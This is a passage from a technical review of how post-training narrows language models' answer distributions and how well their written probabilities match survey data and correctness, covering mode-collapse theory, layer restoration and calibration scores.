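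These comparisons have a flaw. Base models do not reliably follow bare instructions, so Jang and colleagues showed them three worked examples before each question, while the tuned models got only the question, in their usual chat format. Some of the gap might come from the prompts. A second test removes this difference. The researchers subtracted the base model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from the tuned model's, which leaves the tuning update τ, and then added a chosen fraction α of it back:

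θ(α) = θ_base + α τ

This is the base model at α = 0 and the released assistant at α = 1, while α = 1.25 gives an exaggerated version that nobody trained. Every version got the same prompt with three examples. Qwen's mean TV rose from 0.20 at α = 0 to 0.29 at 0.5, 0.46 at 1 and 0.52 at 1.25. The probability of its most likely answer rose from 0.59 at α = 0 to 0.95 at 1.25. In a second family, OLMo-2 from the Allen Institute for AI, a quarter of the supervised update made no difference, but the full update raised mean TV from 0.24 to 0.32, and the exaggerated update raised it to 0.41.

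Holding the prompt fixed reduces the gap between Qwen's base and assistant versions from 0.34 to 0.26, so the prompt format accounts for roughly a quarter of the original difference and the weights account for the rest.

More training alone does not have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder is the same base model with trillions of tokens of further pretraining and no instruction tuning. Its mean TV was 0.17, slightly better than the base model's 0.20.

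Gu and colleagues avoided sampling error by reading the models' first-token probabilities directly. They asked for a uniformly random digit from 0 to 9, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Qwen3-8B-Base gave every digit between 5% and 14%, and the base version of OLMo-3 nearly did too. Their TV distances from uniform were about 0.12 and 0.11, respectively. The post-trained Qwen3-8B put 97% of its probability on two digits, a distance of about 0.77, and OLMo3-7B-Think put 69% on the digit 3 and 15% on 7, a distance of about 0.65. Both post-trained models normally reason before they answer, so these were unusual conditions for them, but their final answers after reasoning were also far from uniform.

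### Where in the pipeline the spread disappears

The developers of OLMo-2 released a checkpoint after every stage, and two teams have measured different things on the same four models. Jang and colleagues measured how far each model's output distribution was from the one given in the prompt. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured the variety of ordinary replies. They collected ten replies to each prompt and ran them in sequence through a separate base model. If the replies are all alike, the later ones are easy to predict from the earlier ones. The score is how hard the last reply still is to predict, scaled down when the replies are incoherent so that random noise does not count as variety.

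| OLMo-2-7B checkpoint | Mean TV from the stated target | Variety of replies to 150 everyday prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 | 0.481 |
| After supervised tuning | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| After DPO | 0.411 | 0.286 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 | 0.281 |

Both measures worsen at every stage, but supervised tuning accounts for about three quarters of the lost variety and only two fifths of the added sampling error. DPO adds about as much sampling error as supervised tuning did. (Khoriaty and colleagues describe DPO's reduction in variety as significant on both of their prompt sets, but their table lists a p-value of 1.0 for the set discussed here.) A model can evidently lose much of its variety in free text before it loses the ability to split its answers on request, so measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other.

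Kirk and colleagues had already reported the narrowing in 2023, when they found that RLHF reduced variety both among the replies to a single prompt and across prompts. In the same year, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 plotted the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The probability that the model gave an answer was close to how often such answers were correct before post-training, but the two diverged visibly afterwards. The plots concern how often answers are correct, whereas Kirk and colleagues studied variety among acceptable answers, but both results encouraged the view that preference tuning damages a distribution that pretraining had got right.

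Later work has complicated that view, mostly by showing how much depends on the training data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three routes from one base model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The "Think" route trains the model to reason at length, and the "Instruct" route trains it to answer directly. Both use supervised tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The third, "RL-Zero", applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. For each of 15 tasks, the researchers sampled 16 replies per prompt and measured how much the replies differed in meaning.

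On the Think route, supervised tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety, and DPO only another 4%. On the Instruct route, supervised tuning removed 38% and DPO another 23%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the supervised data. The Think examples came from two teacher models, so the student learned a narrow range of replies, whereas the Instruct examples came from more sources. The Instruct model also started from the Think model's supervised checkpoint and regained a median of 40% of the variety that model had lost, so supervised tuning on broader data can also widen a model's range. This left more variety for DPO to remove. The two models ended with similar shares of the base model's variety, 34% for Think and 38% for Instruct.

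RL-Zero kept 93%, but it also had many of the base model's weaknesses. Its versions solved between 50% and 61% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, and judges preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time.

Some of the variety that the other routes lost was variety among wrong replies, which shrinks as a model makes fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct replies alone. The share of the loss that remained was 83% on a test of following formatting instructions, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and less than 10% on one of two coding tests. A fall in overall variety can therefore overstate the harm, sometimes greatly.

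The collapse also makes the spread of repeated answers a poor indicator of uncertainty. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, the most common of 16 answers was correct less often than the model's single best answer, because the models gave the same misconception repeatedly.

### What the checkpoints leave unsettled

These comparisons don't identify which part of post-training causes the damage. In OLMo-2, DPO started from a model that supervised tuning had already narrowed, so the rise of 0.09 at that stage is the effect of one DPO dataset at one point in one sequence. DPO straight after pretraining might have had a larger or smaller effect. Karouzos and colleagues compare routes with different data, but one route begins partway along the other.

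The weight-scaling test gives stronger evidence of a cause, because the researchers changed only the weights and the distance changed with them. But it points to the update as a whole and can't separate the effects of its data, method and chat formatting. Separating them would require training one base model with every combination of method and data, several times each. The comparisons also include no models larger than 7 to 8 billion parameters. Jang and colleagues could test much larger assistants, but had no matching base models for them.

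The cause has not been established, but there are two mathematical accounts of reward-based training that could explain it. They make different predictions about which answers a model will still produce after training.

### A preference for typical text

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed verbalized sampling as a remedy, attribute the problem to the people who rate replies. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and trust what is easy to read. If raters do the same, they will favour the more typical of two equally good replies, a tendency Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias.

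Its effect follows from the usual objective of RLHF. The trained model π should earn a high average reward r without moving too far from the starting model π₀:

maximize Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

The sum runs over possible replies y, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. At the optimum, no small transfer of probability from one reply to another can improve the total, which requires r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) to have the same value for every reply. Rearranging gives

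π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Now suppose that the reward has two parts, the reply's real merit and a bonus for being typical. A base model assigns typical text a high probability, so the logarithm of that probability can stand in for typicality:

r(y) = merit(y) + α ln π₀(y)

Here α is the strength of the raters' bias, unrelated to the fraction in the weight-scaling test. Substituting this into the optimum turns the bonus into an exponent:

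π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ exp(merit(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When replies are equally good, the last factor cancels, and the tuned model's distribution over them is a sharpened version of the starting model's. For example, α = 0.4 and β = 0.1 give γ = 5. If the starting model splits 60/40 between two equally good answers, the fifth powers are 0.078 and 0.010, which rescale to about 88/12. Even if nobody thinks Lisbon is the best destination, a starting split of 50/30/20 among Lisbon, Porto and Faro becomes 92/7/1, close to the 95/4/1 in the original example.

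The same arithmetic would spoil calibration. Suppose raters cannot tell which of two factual answers is right, and the base model gives the more likely answer a probability of 60%, and that answer is right 60% of the time. With an exponent of 5, the answer's probability rises to 88%, but it is still right 60% of the time.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The reply to which a base model assigned the higher probability also tended to have the higher helpfulness score. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and these results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

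These estimates are better evidence that the bias exists than of its size. They use the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole reply, so substituting 0.57 into the formula would not give the exponent. Equally correct replies can also differ in clarity, and if typical replies are often clearer, some of the apparent bias may be a reasonable preference for clarity.

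GPT-4o's measured probabilities suggest that sharpening explains at most part of its inaccurate sampling. If GPT-4o were a sharpened copy of a base model that sampled correctly, one exponent should fit every target. That exponent equals the temperature that would undo the sharpening, which for GPT-4o ranged from about 7 to above 55 depending on the target. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's base model, which may itself have sampled badly.

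### Reward without any bias

Even unbiased rewards can concentrate a model's answers. Dividing the optimum's formula for one reply by the formula for another gives their relative probability:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw two conclusions from this ratio. First, when the penalty is weak, small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. With β at 0.001, which they give as an example of weak regularization, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At β = 0.1, the same advantage would multiply them by only 1.1. Second, when two answers earn equal rewards, as is common when a program marks answers right or wrong, the exponential equals 1 and the answers keep the odds the starting model gave them.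 An answer that was rare before training therefore stays rare relative to others with the same reward, however high that reward is.

So for equally good answers the theoretical optimum preserves the starting model's proportions and does not sharpen them. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training can concentrate even these. They study the path that training takes when it simply maximizes average reward. Let pᵢ be the probability of answer i, and let its advantage aᵢ be its reward minus the current average. Under idealized training in small steps, the odds between two answers change at the rate

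d/dt ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ

The probabilities on the right-hand side cause the problem. A common answer comes up more often during training, so training reinforces it more.

Suppose a model is asked to name a Portuguese city and answers Lisbon 50% of the time, Porto 30% and Madrid 20%. It earns a reward of 1 for a Portuguese city and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.8, so Lisbon and Porto both have an advantage of 0.2. The expected update to each city's logit is proportional to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for Lisbon and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for Porto. Lisbon therefore becomes more likely relative to Porto, even though both earn the same reward. If training continues this way until Madrid is down to 1%, Lisbon has about 78% and Porto 21%. Reducing Madrid to 1% while keeping the original odds between Lisbon and Porto would have left them at about 62%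 and 37%.

In this example the drift slows as Madrid disappears, because once nearly every answer gets the maximum score, no answer has much of an advantage. If all answers scored the same from the start, the equation would predict no change. The drift therefore requires either some worse answers or random imbalances in which answers come up during training, and real training has plenty of both. In a simple simulated grid with four equally rewarding regions, Sinha and colleagues found that a model trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for staying random.

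They also say that the result holds with or without a KL penalty. This claim is too strong, because their equation describes only the reward. A penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point. When rewards are equal, the reward and the penalty balance at the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues describe, where the model keeps its original odds.

A real model may not be able to reach that optimum. With pass-or-fail rewards and a very weak penalty, the ideal result is the base model with its invalid answers filtered out and the rest in their original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network usually cannot represent this filtered distribution exactly. It can, however, repeat a few answers that are sure to pass, so a weak penalty tends to push it toward doing that. The argument predicts the direction of the change but not how far a given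 model will go.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, extend this concern from answers to solution methods. They group a model's solutions into strategies, which are sets of solutions that training strengthens or weakens together. They prove that GRPO and two related algorithms come to favour a single strategy under certain conditions on step size and solution length. A fixed KL penalty is not guaranteed to prevent this, because a large enough reward gap between the best strategy and the next outweighs it. In their experiments, accuracy rose for a while and then fell abruptly, including in runs with a fixed KL penalty.

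The Olmo 3 results suggest that reinforcement learning does not inevitably cause a large loss of variety. RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety, even though it used no KL penalty and so nothing in its objective held it near the base model. On the Think route, reinforcement learning slightly increased variety. The effect was severe on only one task, the grade-school mathematics problems, where reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct model's variety by 37% of the base model's. The pressure that the theory describes is real, but a training run may end long before it has its full effect.

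Neither account applies to supervised tuning, which has no reward but still caused much of the damage in OLMo-2, Olmo 3 and Mistral. The simpler explanation is probably that supervised tuning teaches a model to match the frequencies in its training examples. A dataset from two teacher models has little variety to match, and one with a single good reply per request never shows that a request can have several.

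### Putting base weights back

Undoing some of the weight changes made in post-training might restore any variety the model's outputs lost. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) tried this without any training, by replacing one block of consecutive layers in the tuned model with the same layers from its base model.

To choose the block, they asked each model for random digits and letters within a stated range and read the probabilities of the first token. They tried every possible block and chose the one that spread probability most evenly over the valid answers while keeping their total probability at 90% or more of its original level. The chosen block had six layers in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 in Qwen2.5-7B and 11 in Gemma-2-9B.

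The choice also worked on other tasks. In poems, stories and jokes, variety rose by 42.5% on average, while the quality score from a judging model fell by 2.1%. On 40 open questions, such as naming a US national park, the models gave 170% more of the possible correct answers, while the share of answers that were correct fell by 1.8%. Averaging all the weights of the two models, which resembles the scaling test of Jang and colleagues, increased variety in creative writing by less (27.3%) and reduced quality by more (6.0%). Restoring the same number of layers at the bottom of the stack instead had little effect, and restoring them at the top badly damaged Qwen's answers.

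A model can therefore follow instructions nearly as well as before and still give much more varied outputs, so most of the collapse is not necessary for a useful assistant. But the recovered variety came from the base model's weights, so the experiment does not show that the tuned weights still contained it.

The lists that models write give better evidence on that point. Jang and colleagues asked the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B for 20 answers in one reply, in the proportions that the prompt gave. The mean TV from the five targets was 0.08 for the base model's lists and 0.06 for the tuned model's. Post-training therefore preserved or slightly improved this ability, while sampling one answer at a time got worse. This is encouraging for a proposal that takes its training target from what the tuned model writes.

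It also distinguishes the proposal from an attempt to recover the base model. Zhang, Wang and Soh selected for an even spread, which is the right target for a random digit but not for most other questions. The proportions of a base model's answers follow how often its training text mentions each answer. For a simulated survey, the target has to come from how people actually answer, not from an even spread or the frequencies in text.

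## Comparisons with human survey answers

Opinion surveys record how people answer, and a prompt can include a survey question without the results. If a model then writes accurate percentages, it must have learned them, or something that implies them, in training. Surveys can therefore test whether the probabilities a model states reflect knowledge that makes them useful training targets.

Researchers start with a multiple-choice question that many people have answered, and get the model's estimate of the results in two ways. They can tell the model to answer as a member of a group, such as Democrats or Mongolians, and either count its answers over many calls or read the probabilities of the answer letters. They can also ask it to write the percentage of the group that would choose each option. They then measure how far each estimate is from the real results. A useful baseline is to give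 every option the same percentage, which requires no knowledge.

### Written percentages against answer letters

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, made this comparison with three sets of questions. One has 100 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, and another has 100 from international surveys. For the third, 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The researchers also asked each model for 30 answers in a single reply. The table gives the mean TV from the real answers.

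| Model | Written percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Assigning equal percentages to every answer gives a mean total variation distance of 0.363 from the human survey answers. Every model's written percentages are closer than that, but the token probabilities are further away for all three models where they are available. Answers sampled in separate calls follow the token probabilities, so these figures indicate how much the proposed training could help. If GPT-4 sampled answers at the percentages it writes, its distance would fall from 0.55 to 0.23.

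The gap between written percentages and the 30 answers is harder to interpret because chance may explain part of it. Even 30 truly random draws from the real answers would have a mean TV of 0.115. All the figures also average over prompts that name only the group and prompts that add the group's real percentages on five similar questions. The added percentages helped most models, so lists written without them are probably somewhat worse than the table suggests.

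The amount of knowledge an error of 0.23 represents depends on the questions. On the international set, equal percentages for every answer give an error of 0.486, while Opus's lists have an error of 0.241, so the lists clearly contain information about particular countries. On the two American sets, the averages imply an error of about 0.30 for equal percentages, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's lists. Crowd workers who guessed the same survey results had an error of 0.250. Meister and colleagues do not find GPT-4's lower error encouraging, because people are poor judges of what their political opponents think and nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

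Some of the models' accuracy could also come from memory, since survey results are public. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) checked for this by asking three models for the published results of the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and telling them to answer only if they recalled the figures. In every run, all three replied that they did not. A model's report about its own memory is weak evidence, and the paper acknowledges that the training data could still have included individual respondents' answers. If memory explains some of the accuracy, the lists will be less reliable on questions that no survey has asked.

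### Personas that rarely change their answer

Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on silicon sampling, in which social scientists use a model to simulate survey respondents. They took 100 OpinionQA questions with five ordered options and wrote 100 personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and party drawn from Pew's data. They called the model once per persona for each question and pooled the answers. The mean total variation (TV) distance from Pew's results was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when a single call asked for the population's percentages without a persona. With 100 draws over five options, chance alone would produce a mean TV of at most about 0.08, which is too small to explain the difference.

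To test how much each persona's answers varied, GPT-4o was given 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each. It gave the same answer every time in 57 of them, and one answer in more than 90% of calls in 80. A persona with six attributes stands for many people who share those attributes and still disagree, and the pooled answers lose that disagreement, although any one real person might be just as consistent as GPT-4o.

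Poorly chosen personas do not explain the error. When the researchers drew each question's personas from the people who had answered it, the mean TV was 0.48, not significantly different from before. The sampling error is also not limited to unfamiliar topics. Across the 100 questions, the error of the written list was almost uncorrelated with the error of the pooled answers (a rank correlation of 0.008). On the 25 questions with the least accurate lists, the lists had a lower mean error than the pooled answers, 0.34 against 0.49. This is the study's most useful result for the training proposal, because it suggests that even GPT-4o's worse lists would on average be better targets than its current behaviour.

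The same pattern held for three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their written lists had mean errors between 0.24 and 0.29, while their pooled answers had mean errors between 0.44 and 0.53.

### Varying the prompt

Jang and colleagues' method of varying the prompt from call to call also suits simulated surveys that need a separate answer from each persona. For multiple-choice questions, each call randomly combines one of four option orders, one of three question phrasings and one of three positions for the persona description. The method cut GPT-4o's mean TV from 0.46 to 0.36 without extra calls.

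In a test on 13 of the questions, changing only the order of the options gave 60% of the improvement, and changing only the phrasing gave 56%. Changing both gave 99%, so the position of the persona hardly mattered. Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave about 15%.

A lower TV alone does not show that the added variation is realistic, because when answers have collapsed onto one option, almost any variation brings them closer to the real distribution. Random noise would also blur the difference between Democratic and Republican personas, so Jang and colleagues compared that difference with the gap between real Democrats and Republicans. Across 25 questions, the correlation between simulated and real gaps rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the share of questions where the simulated gap had the right direction rose from 64% to 76%.

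The pooled answers also moved towards the model's own written percentages. For Qwen3-8B, the total variation distance between the two fell from 0.51 to 0.29, while the pooled answers were 0.36 from an equal split. Ordinary sampling can therefore reproduce some of the variety in the written percentages, but much of the gap remains. Jang and colleagues do not explain why the order of the options changes the answer.

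### Lists that are too even

A written list can be closer to the real answers than the model's samples and still have a systematic error. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, measured how evenly different distributions spread their probability, using normalized entropy:

H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) / ln n

where n is the number of options. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options have equal shares. The written list of 50/30/20 for Lisbon, Porto and Faro has a normalized entropy of 0.94, and the sampled 95/4/1 has 0.20.

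On the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions, human answers averaged 0.77. The token probabilities of three large open models averaged between 0.17 and 0.51, and their written lists between 0.83 and 0.87. The models therefore sample too narrowly but describe opinion as more evenly divided than it is. The same held for six models on the three question sets from Meister and colleagues, with averages of 0.32 for token probabilities, 0.75 for people and 0.85 for written lists.

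The written list and the token probabilities often disagree about which answer is most popular. When Liu and colleagues told the three open models to answer as a typical respondent from a given country, the two methods gave different top answers on 37% of the survey questions. They scored each top answer by its distance from the most common human answer on the scale, with 1 for an exact match. The two methods were about equally accurate, with written lists scoring between 0.77 and 0.81 and token probabilities between 0.75 and 0.81. The advantage of the lists is almost entirely in how they spread probability over the options.

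### Why Mongolia ranked second

Equal probabilities can score well against an evenly divided population even if they reflect no knowledge of it. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives each 25%. The total variation distance (TV) between the model's probabilities and a country's answers is 0.10 if the country splits 30/30/20/20, but 0.45 if it splits 70/20/5/5.

Liu and colleagues found a striking case of this with OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. They asked the model for percentages without naming a country and compared its lists with each country's answers. Their alignment score is based on Wasserstein distance, which counts how much probability has to move and how far along the answer scale:

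score = 1 − (1 / (n − 1)) Σₖ |P(k) − Q(k)|

Here P(k) and Q(k) are the shares of the two distributions that fall on the first k options. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Mongolia came second of the 66, just behind the United States, although the model's training data contain almost no Mongolian text.

| Country | Score of OLMo's lists | Score of equal percentages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 0.092 |
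| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 0.025 |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.017 |

Mongolian opinion is so evenly divided that giving every answer an equal percentage already scores 0.863. The model's lists improve on equal percentages much less for Mongolia than for the United States. The prompt named no country, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do if asked about Mongolians. A high score can reflect evenly divided opinion rather than accurate lists, so any study that uses written lists as training targets should compare them with equal percentages for each population.

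### Combining the list with the token probabilities

Liu and colleagues try to reconcile the two distributions with a weighted average:

D = w × (token probabilities) + (1 − w) × (written list)

They choose the weight w to keep D close to the written list, with a penalty whenever D and the token probabilities have different top answers. Suppose the written list is Porto 50%, Lisbon 30%, Faro 20%, and the token probabilities are Lisbon 95%, Porto 4%, Faro 1%. If the token probabilities get a weight of w = 0.2, D is Lisbon 43%, Porto 41%, Faro 16%. This keeps most of the list's variety but puts Lisbon first, as the token probabilities do.

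Across six models and the three question sets, the average had the same top answer as the token probabilities on 95.6% of questions, compared with 71.6% for the written list alone. Its mean TV from human answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. The average was spread almost as widely as human answers, with an entropy of 0.73 against 0.75, but it still fit them worse, which suggests that it often puts the extra probability on the wrong option.

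The method summarizes the model better but doesn't change its weights or its answers, so a user who asks for a city still gets Lisbon 95 times in 100. Liu and colleagues value agreement with the model's own top answer as much as closeness to human answers. That makes sense if the goal is to describe the model faithfully, but not if it is to simulate people. The training proposal, by contrast, changes the model's answers to fit the list.

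The averaged distribution lowered Mongolia's rank under OLMo from second to tenth. Any method that makes the lists less even tends to do this, so the fall alone does not show that the new ranking is better. As an outside check, Liu and colleagues compared the scores for 11 countries with the models' results on a test of everyday cultural knowledge. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the averaged distribution correlated better with those results than the written list did, although the token probabilities alone did best in four.

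### Models tuned on human behaviour

The evidence so far comes from general-purpose models. *BehaviorBench* adds models trained specifically on human behaviour and extends the comparison to economic games and personality tests. The researchers pool many individual predictions from a model in the simulated condition, and ask it for the whole distribution at once in the written condition.

General-purpose models mostly did better in the written condition. In single-round economic games, with choices rescaled to run from 0 to 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro's mean Wasserstein distance from human choices was 21.3 in the simulated condition and 5.4 in the written one. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 26.7 and 8.9. Centaur-70B, a model tuned on psychology experiments, did better in the simulated condition, with a distance of 16.9 compared with 32.3 in the written one. By average rank over nine tasks, Centaur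 came second in the simulated condition and last in the written one.

*BehaviorBench* describes this reversal as a general tendency of behaviour-tuned models, but its results only partly support that. Centaur's simulated answers were better on all nine tasks. For the other three behaviour-tuned models with results in both conditions, simulation was better in 13 of 27 cases and writing in the other 14. Centaur therefore accounts for much of the pattern, and the kind of tuning evidently matters.

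Centaur's simulated answers also varied nearly as much as human answers. Over the nine tasks, their standard deviation was 93% of the human figure, compared with 53% to 70% for the leading general-purpose models. However, Claude Opus 5, the best of those models, predicted the average human answer more accurately, with an error of 0.26 human standard deviations compared with Centaur's 0.38.

*BehaviorBench* also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B on about 650,000 examples, mostly the choices and answers of individual people. Distributional results improved by 46% to 63%, and individual predictions by 4% to 12%. So where enough human data exist, ordinary fine-tuning can make a model's samples more realistic without using a written list of probabilities as the target. Centaur is a reason for caution, because a model that samples well may write poor lists, and training it towards its own list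 would then make its answers worse.

### What training towards the list would change

For most general-purpose models, the main gain would be a more realistic spread of answers. Suppose people's answers to a four-option question split 60/25/10/5, the model's token probabilities are 90/8/1/1, and its written list is 50/30/12/8. The normalized entropies are about 0.75, 0.28 and 0.84, close to the averages that Liu and colleagues measured for people, token probabilities and written lists. If training worked perfectly, the model would sample from its written list, and the TV between its answers and people's would fall from 0.30 to 0.10. The remaining error would come from the list itself, which gives the rarest answer 8% instead of 5% and the most common answer 50% instead of 60%.

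A developer could correct for this before training by sharpening the written probabilities. Raising each one to the power 1.3 and rescaling gives about 57/29/9/5, which is 0.04 from the human answers. But the developer would need real survey data to choose the exponent, and an exponent that suits a typical question would make the probabilities less accurate on questions where opinion is evenly divided.

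If a list ranks the wrong answer highest, sharpening it will not correct the error. Training would change the model's most frequent answer on roughly a third of questions, and the World Values Survey results give little reason to expect the new answers to be right more often than the old ones.

Training could also make stereotypes more consistent. When Meister and colleagues told models to answer as Democrats, the simulated Democrats answered that they were "very likely" to read a given book 25% of the time, compared with 12% for real Democrats, and "very unlikely" 13% of the time, compared with 33%. Giving the models real percentages from similar questions reduced this error considerably, so a developer who has such data should include it when asking the model to state its probabilities.

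The target must also match the kind of answer the model will give. Jang and colleagues' most accurate lists describe the whole population. Training every persona to sample from the same list would improve the survey totals, but simulated Democrats and Republicans would answer alike. Simulating individuals requires a separate list for each persona. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) uses a suitable format, in which the model writes percentages as each persona and the researchers average them. These lists are harder to check because a survey with thousands of respondents may include only a handful who share all of a persona's attributes.

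## Tests of stated confidence against token probabilities

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can compare a model's verbalized confidence, its stated probability that its answer is correct, with how often answers given with that confidence are correct. This is another test of whether the probabilities that models write mean anything. It also shows a problem with the training proposal, because even an accurate 70% confidence in an answer is no reason to give that answer in only 70% of runs.

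### Three scores for a stated probability

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence in five answers, four of which are correct, and 60% confidence in the other five, two of which are correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by their stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

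Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15. With real data, researchers usually sort the answers into about ten confidence ranges.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome z, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − z)²

It is 0.225 in the example. Lower is better for both scores.

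Discrimination is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in ten, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

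The three scores can disagree, as two changes to the stated numbers show:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on the first five, 60% on the rest | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on the first five, 40% on the rest | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

A model that always states its average accuracy has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help you decide which answers to double-check. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 came close to this on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. It stated 100% confidence in every answer and got 93.6% of them right, so its ECE was only 0.064.

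### Early results

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to addition and subtraction problems. Each training example contained a question, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence equal to its accuracy on problems of that type. On new questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the written confidence did better than the token probabilities of the answer, with a Brier score of 0.220 against 0.374. On multiplication and division, the token probabilities did better, with 0.104 against 0.155, and the written confidence was no better than stating the same confidence every time.

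*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) studied token probabilities in base models with up to 52 billion parameters. When a multiple-choice question listed its options by letter, the probability a model gave a letter was close to how often options given that probability were correct, and the match improved with model size. An RLHF version of the model looked badly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three test sets. No single temperature could similarly correct GPT-4o's sampling.

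OpenAI's plot of GPT-4 before and after post-training added to the suspicion that RLHF damages token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested whether written confidence could replace them. Several of the models did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers asked each question ten times and used the share of runs that gave the most common answer. They thus compared written confidence with the sampling distribution, the comparison that matters for the training proposal. The table shows the ECE on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

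| Model | Share of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, best of four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

When the models wrote a single guess, the stated probability was better calibrated than the sample share for three models and worse for two. When they wrote four guesses with a probability for each, the probability for the top guess was better calibrated than the sample share for all five. Such a list is close to a verbalized distribution, so this result is encouraging for the lists that the proposal would use. However, on a measure of accuracy among a model's most confident answers, the lists scored below the sample shares for every model except GPT-3.5.

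Xiong and colleagues found a similar split. Across five models, stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and even GPT-4's had an average AUROC of only 0.63. They then asked GPT-3.5 each question five times, with step-by-step reasoning, and used the agreement among the answers as the confidence. AUROC rose from 0.55 for a stated number to 0.93 for agreement on the grade-school mathematics problems, and from 0.56 to 0.73 over five datasets. Asking for a written list of guesses gave about the same average ECE as agreement (0.178 against 0.187) but a lower AUROC (0.65).

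Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* that token probabilities indicated correctness better than stated confidence did. They asked four models to follow each answer with "certain" or "uncertain", and separately marked an answer as certain when its token probabilities passed a threshold. GPT-3.5's stated certainty matched whether its answer was correct 53% of the time, while the threshold did so 67% of the time. For Llama 2, the figures were 45% and 73%. But Llama 2 answered only 30% of the questions correctly, so marking every answer "uncertain" would have scored 70%. Ni and colleagues also chose the threshold using questions from the same dataset with known answers, which gave it an advantage.

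These studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Tian and colleagues compare stated percentages with the share of samples that give the same answer, mostly on calibration. Xiong and colleagues report an advantage for agreement among samples, but mainly in ranking. Ni and colleagues allow the written confidence only two values.

### Same answers, different prompts

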